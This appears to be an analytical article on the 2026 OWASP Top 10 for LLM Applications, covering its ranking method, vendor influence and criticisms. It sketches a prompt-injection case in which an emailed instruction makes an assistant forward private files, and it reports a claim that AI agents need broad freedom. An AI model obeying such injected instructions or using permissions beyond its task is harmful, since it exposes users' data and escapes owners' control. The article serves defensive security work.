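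Security companies use the list's numbering as a common vocabulary. Respan, which sells software that customers use to attack their own AI agents, labels each confirmed finding with an OWASP identifier. In its 2026 guide *OWASP LLM Top 10*, the company wrote that OWASP's documents appear in procurement questionnaires, audit findings and internal engineering standards, and that auditors and buyers treat them as a baseline even though they have no legal force. This is plausible, but Respan offers no supporting figures and benefits if customers believe it.

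The praise in OWASP's press release came from executives at five companies that sell security for AI systems. Evoke Security and WitnessAI had just become sponsors, and Palo Alto Networks contributes to the list. Michael Bargury of Zenity, whom OWASP names as one of the project's workstream leads, commended the edition's finding on excessive agency. Their support is good evidence that the industry finds the list useful, but it does little to show that the list contains the right ten risks. *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026* (Meiri, 2026) likewise analyzes the new edition while promoting Akamai's firewall for AI.

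The list's influence on formal standards is harder to establish. OWASP's *AI Exchange* claims to have shaped ISO/IEC 27090, an international standard on AI security, and the draft security standard for the EU's AI Act, but it is a separate project with its own, much longer guide. The Top 10 refers readers to frameworks from NIST, the US standards agency, but this doesn't show that NIST has adopted the list.

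Eric (2026), a practitioner with no obvious commercial interest in the list, wrote down the most important risks he could think of before consulting it. He described the exercise in *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽*, an article on the Taiwanese technology site iThome. He chose prompt injection, excessive permissions and revealing too much information, which matched four of the ten entries. He missed supply chain, poisoning, unbounded consumption and misinformation, among others. Dawson had led the poisoning and consumption entries for the 2025 edition.

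Eric had also predicted that the advice in about seven entries would amount to controls he already knew, such as giving a model only the permissions it needs. He counted six and a half. He attributed the misses to thinking about what happens during a single request, when someone can tamper with a model or its data long before a user types anything. This is only one person's exercise, but it shows how the list can make readers aware of risks they had overlooked.

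### What users asked for

After the survey on version 1.1 showed concern about data privacy, Sensitive Information Disclosure rose from sixth place to second. Some respondents had also wanted more advice on bias, but it never got its own entry. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the 2026 edition treats biased content as a possible result of prompt injection and biased data as a cause of misinformation.

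OWASP's public issue tracker contains more specific requests about version 1.1. The ones below were still open in spring 2024, and the last column compares them with later editions.

| Request | Opened | What happened in later editions |
|---|---|---|
| Map each risk to CWE (Dawson) | 18 October 2023 | The 2026 edition maps all ten |
| Add RAG to the diagram | 4 November 2023 | RAG gained an entry in 2025, which appears in the 2026 diagram |
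| Add an example of prompt injection in agents | 11 November 2023 | OWASP published a separate Top 10 for agentic applications in December 2025 |
| Repair dead links in the poisoning and supply chain entries | 7 December 2023 | New text replaced both entries |
| Fix mismatches between the PDF and the source text of the poisoning and model theft entries | 3 January 2024 | New text replaced the first entry, and the second merged into Unbounded Consumption |

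The defects were small, but a dead link matters in a document that refers beginners elsewhere for detail. Three of the four reports behind the last two rows concerned Training Data Poisoning and Model Theft, which MLOps Community had attributed to Dawson. The errors may not be his, because a mismatch between a PDF and its source can easily happen in layout.

Dawson filed his own proposal two days after version 1.1 came out. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) is a catalogue of numbered types of software weakness. Security teams already sort their findings by CWE number, so mapping a new risk to CWE lets them fit it into an existing process. For example, if an application displays a model's output without checking it, the output may run as a script in the user's browser. Web developers have long known this weakness as cross-site scripting and have established ways to find and fix it.

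Each entry in the 2025 edition had its own links to outside frameworks. Invicti reported that the 2026 edition replaced these with one appendix, which maps the ten risks to specific versions of nine frameworks, including CWE. Dawson had asked for a CWE mapping almost three years earlier, but it is an obvious idea for a security list, and others may have thought of it independently.

### Criticisms of the list's design

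The ten entries describe different kinds of problems. Programmers can fix Improper Output Handling, but Misinformation comes from a limit of the models, since developers can't build one that is never wrong. Its 2023 predecessor, Overreliance, was about users' habits. A security team therefore can't eliminate all ten problems as it would ordinary software vulnerabilities.

The best reply is that the entries concern applications, not models alone. Respan says misinformation is dangerous because something downstream trusts the wrong answer. A bank can't guarantee that its model will always state a balance correctly, but it can make the application check the figure against the account before moving money. Eric also reads the 2026 entry as describing a failure of the whole system, not a user's carelessness. This reply works less well for an application that only shows its answer to a person, because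 that person may be the only check.

The entries also overlap. Eric's single guess about revealing too much information matched both Sensitive Information Disclosure and Hidden Context Exposure, the new name for System Prompt Leakage. A password in a system prompt belongs under both. Wilson had already said that he never intended the categories to be mutually exclusive. The 2026 edition includes a diagram that makes the overlap more useful. Eric describes it as three rings, with ways into a system on the outside, weaknesses that amplify an attack in the middle, and the resulting harm at the centre. Four entries have dashed outlines because they belong to more than one ring.

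Suppose an attacker emails an instruction to a company's AI assistant, and the assistant, which has permission to send messages, forwards private files to the attacker. The attack begins with prompt injection, gets worse through excessive agency and ends in disclosure. Seeing all three helps someone defending the assistant, but anyone counting incidents has to decide whether to record the attack under one heading or several, and that choice can change the ranking.

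Another complaint is that the list is not a test plan, so a developer can read all ten entries and still not know whether an application has any of the problems. Respan, which sells a testing product, makes this point but also says OWASP addresses it in two companion documents, the AI Testing Guide and the GenAI Red Teaming Guide. The first covers methods and checklists, and the second covers attacks on the model, its implementation, the surrounding system and its behaviour in use.

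Testers still have to work out which risks on the list they can test. They can try prompt injection by talking to a chatbot, but to check for poisoning they need access to the data and the process that built the model. They can't tell from the chatbot alone whether the model was poisoned. Respan sensibly advises them to report such risks as untested rather than passed.

A report that cites a risk by number without the year can also send readers to the wrong one, because "LLM06" meant Excessive Agency in the 2025 edition and means Unbounded Consumption in the 2026 edition. The current edition was hard to find at first. On 5 August 2026, Eric found that OWASP's main page for the list still presented the 2025 edition as the latest, while another page on the same site offered the 2026 edition. The new document's cover was dated 4 August and its download page 3 August, which probably explains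 why accounts of the release date differ by a day.

### How the 2026 edition tested the vote

The 2026 edition was the project's first real attempt to answer the most serious criticism, that votes may not match actual harm. Wilson told ReversingLabs that the project had collected 7,714 incident records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI. The project then built classifiers to sort the records into categories and found that 6,639 records (86%) had enough detail to sort.

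The vote counted for three quarters of the ranking and incident data for one quarter. The project leaders explained that the list is a consensus product, and that one unusual year of data should not override the judgement of hundreds of people. They considered one quarter enough to move an entry when the vote and the data differed widely.

| Entry in the 2026 edition | 2025 rank | 2026 rank |
|---|---|---|
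| Prompt Injection | 1 | 1 |
| Sensitive Information Disclosure | 2 | 2 |
| Excessive Agency | 6 | 3 |
| Supply Chain | 3 | 4 |
| Data and Model Poisoning | 4 | 5 |
| Unbounded Consumption | 10 | 6 |
| Misinformation | 9 | 7 |
| Hidden Context Exposure | 7 | 8 |
| Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | 8 | 9 |
| Improper Output Handling | 5 | 10 |

The vote and the incident data matched most closely on Sensitive Information Disclosure, which ranked near the top of both. Both also supported moving Excessive Agency up. The widest gap was over Misinformation, which ranked near the bottom of the vote but near the top of the incident count. It rose only two places because the vote carried more weight. The project leaders thought voters had underestimated it, since a wrong answer can now trigger an action in another system as well as mislead a reader.

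Voters ranked prompt injection first, but it would have missed the top ten on incident data alone. The project leaders attributed this gap to a "defense effect," in which security teams fight prompt injection so hard that few successful attacks reach a public database.

A weighted average of the two rankings could not have kept prompt injection in first place. It ranked first in the vote and eleventh at best in the incident count, so it would score 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5 (lower is better). If disclosure came second in both, it would score 2 and rank above prompt injection. The project may have used the size of each lead, so that a large lead for prompt injection in the vote outweighed its few incidents. However, Invicti describes the defence effect as the main reason prompt injection stayed first. If so, human judgement affected the ranking twice, through the vote and through the interpretation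 of the data.

The defence effect could be real, but the incident count can't confirm it. Few incidents might mean that defences work, that attackers rarely try injection, or that the classifiers recorded many injection attacks under the harm they caused, such as disclosure. Wilson also told ReversingLabs that attackers were improving their injection techniques faster than models were learning to detect them. His claim fits the defence effect only if most of the protection comes from the software around the model.

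However this is settled, the project's main advice to developers is to assume that someone will eventually fool the model, and to build the rest of the system so that nothing important breaks. Mend.io (2026), in *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, considers this advice a bigger change than anything in the rankings. Dave Hayes of FusionAuth, an identity software company, told ReversingLabs that the previous edition had still left some hope that a model could resist being fooled. The change is partly one of emphasis, because version 1.1 already included a similar warning in 2023.

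Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, disagreed with the higher ranking of Excessive Agency. He told ReversingLabs that an AI system needs considerable freedom to find and repair its own security gaps, so restricting it could leave it less secure. Hayes replied in effect that permissions are the one part of the system a developer can make predictable, and that a fooled agent does far less damage with access to one record than with access to the whole database. Hayes's case is stronger for most current applications, which handle other people's data and don't repair themselves.

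Wilson's recommendations, which include read-only tools and human approval for actions that are hard to reverse, are similar to Hayes's. Constantin (2026), in *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is permitted to do*, points out that Wilson is both the project's co-lead and an executive at the security company Exabeam, and advises readers to keep both roles in mind.

### How much the incident data can show

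Advait Patel, a security engineer who created another OWASP project, told ReversingLabs that the incident data show what has caused real harm. That claim is too strong for records from vulnerability databases. A researcher can report a flaw before anyone exploits it, and a common but harmless flaw can produce more records than a rare but disastrous one. Counting records also gives a leaked email address the same weight as a leaked hospital archive, unless someone adjusts for severity.

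The incident data also probably understate poisoning and excessive computing costs more than they understate misinformation. People can often notice when a chatbot gives them a false answer, but a backdoor may go unnoticed, and a company that runs up an enormous computing bill may pay it without telling anyone. The 1,075 records too vague to sort could add to the distortion if some kinds of incident tend to produce vaguer reports.

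New reporting laws will fill only some of these gaps. Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to notify their national response team within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw. As Constantin notes, the law covers products, not how companies deploy agents. A business that gives a sound product too many permissions could therefore suffer the failure described in Excessive Agency without the Act requiring a report.

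Changes in rank do not directly measure changes in danger, because the 2026 edition also introduced a new method and a new vote and widened several entries. Improper Output Handling fell five places even though it now covers more, including insecure code written by AI assistants. Patel explained that it dropped because other risks had become more urgent, not because it had become safe.

The same caution applies to the three entries that Dawson led for the 2025 edition. Sensitive Information Disclosure stayed second, supported by both votes and incidents. Data and Model Poisoning fell from fourth to fifth only because Excessive Agency moved past it. Unbounded Consumption rose from tenth to sixth, the largest climb on the list, after the project put more emphasis on attacks that cost the victim far more than the attacker.

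Agents make those attacks more expensive. Eilon Cohen of Pillar Security told ReversingLabs that one request to an agent can set off dozens or hundreds of operations, and that an agent stuck in a loop can exhaust a budget even without an attacker. He considers limiting requests to the chatbot insufficient and recommends budgets for each user and session, and caps on how many steps an agent may take. The 2026 entry calls for spending caps, which the 2025 version did not explicitly recommend.
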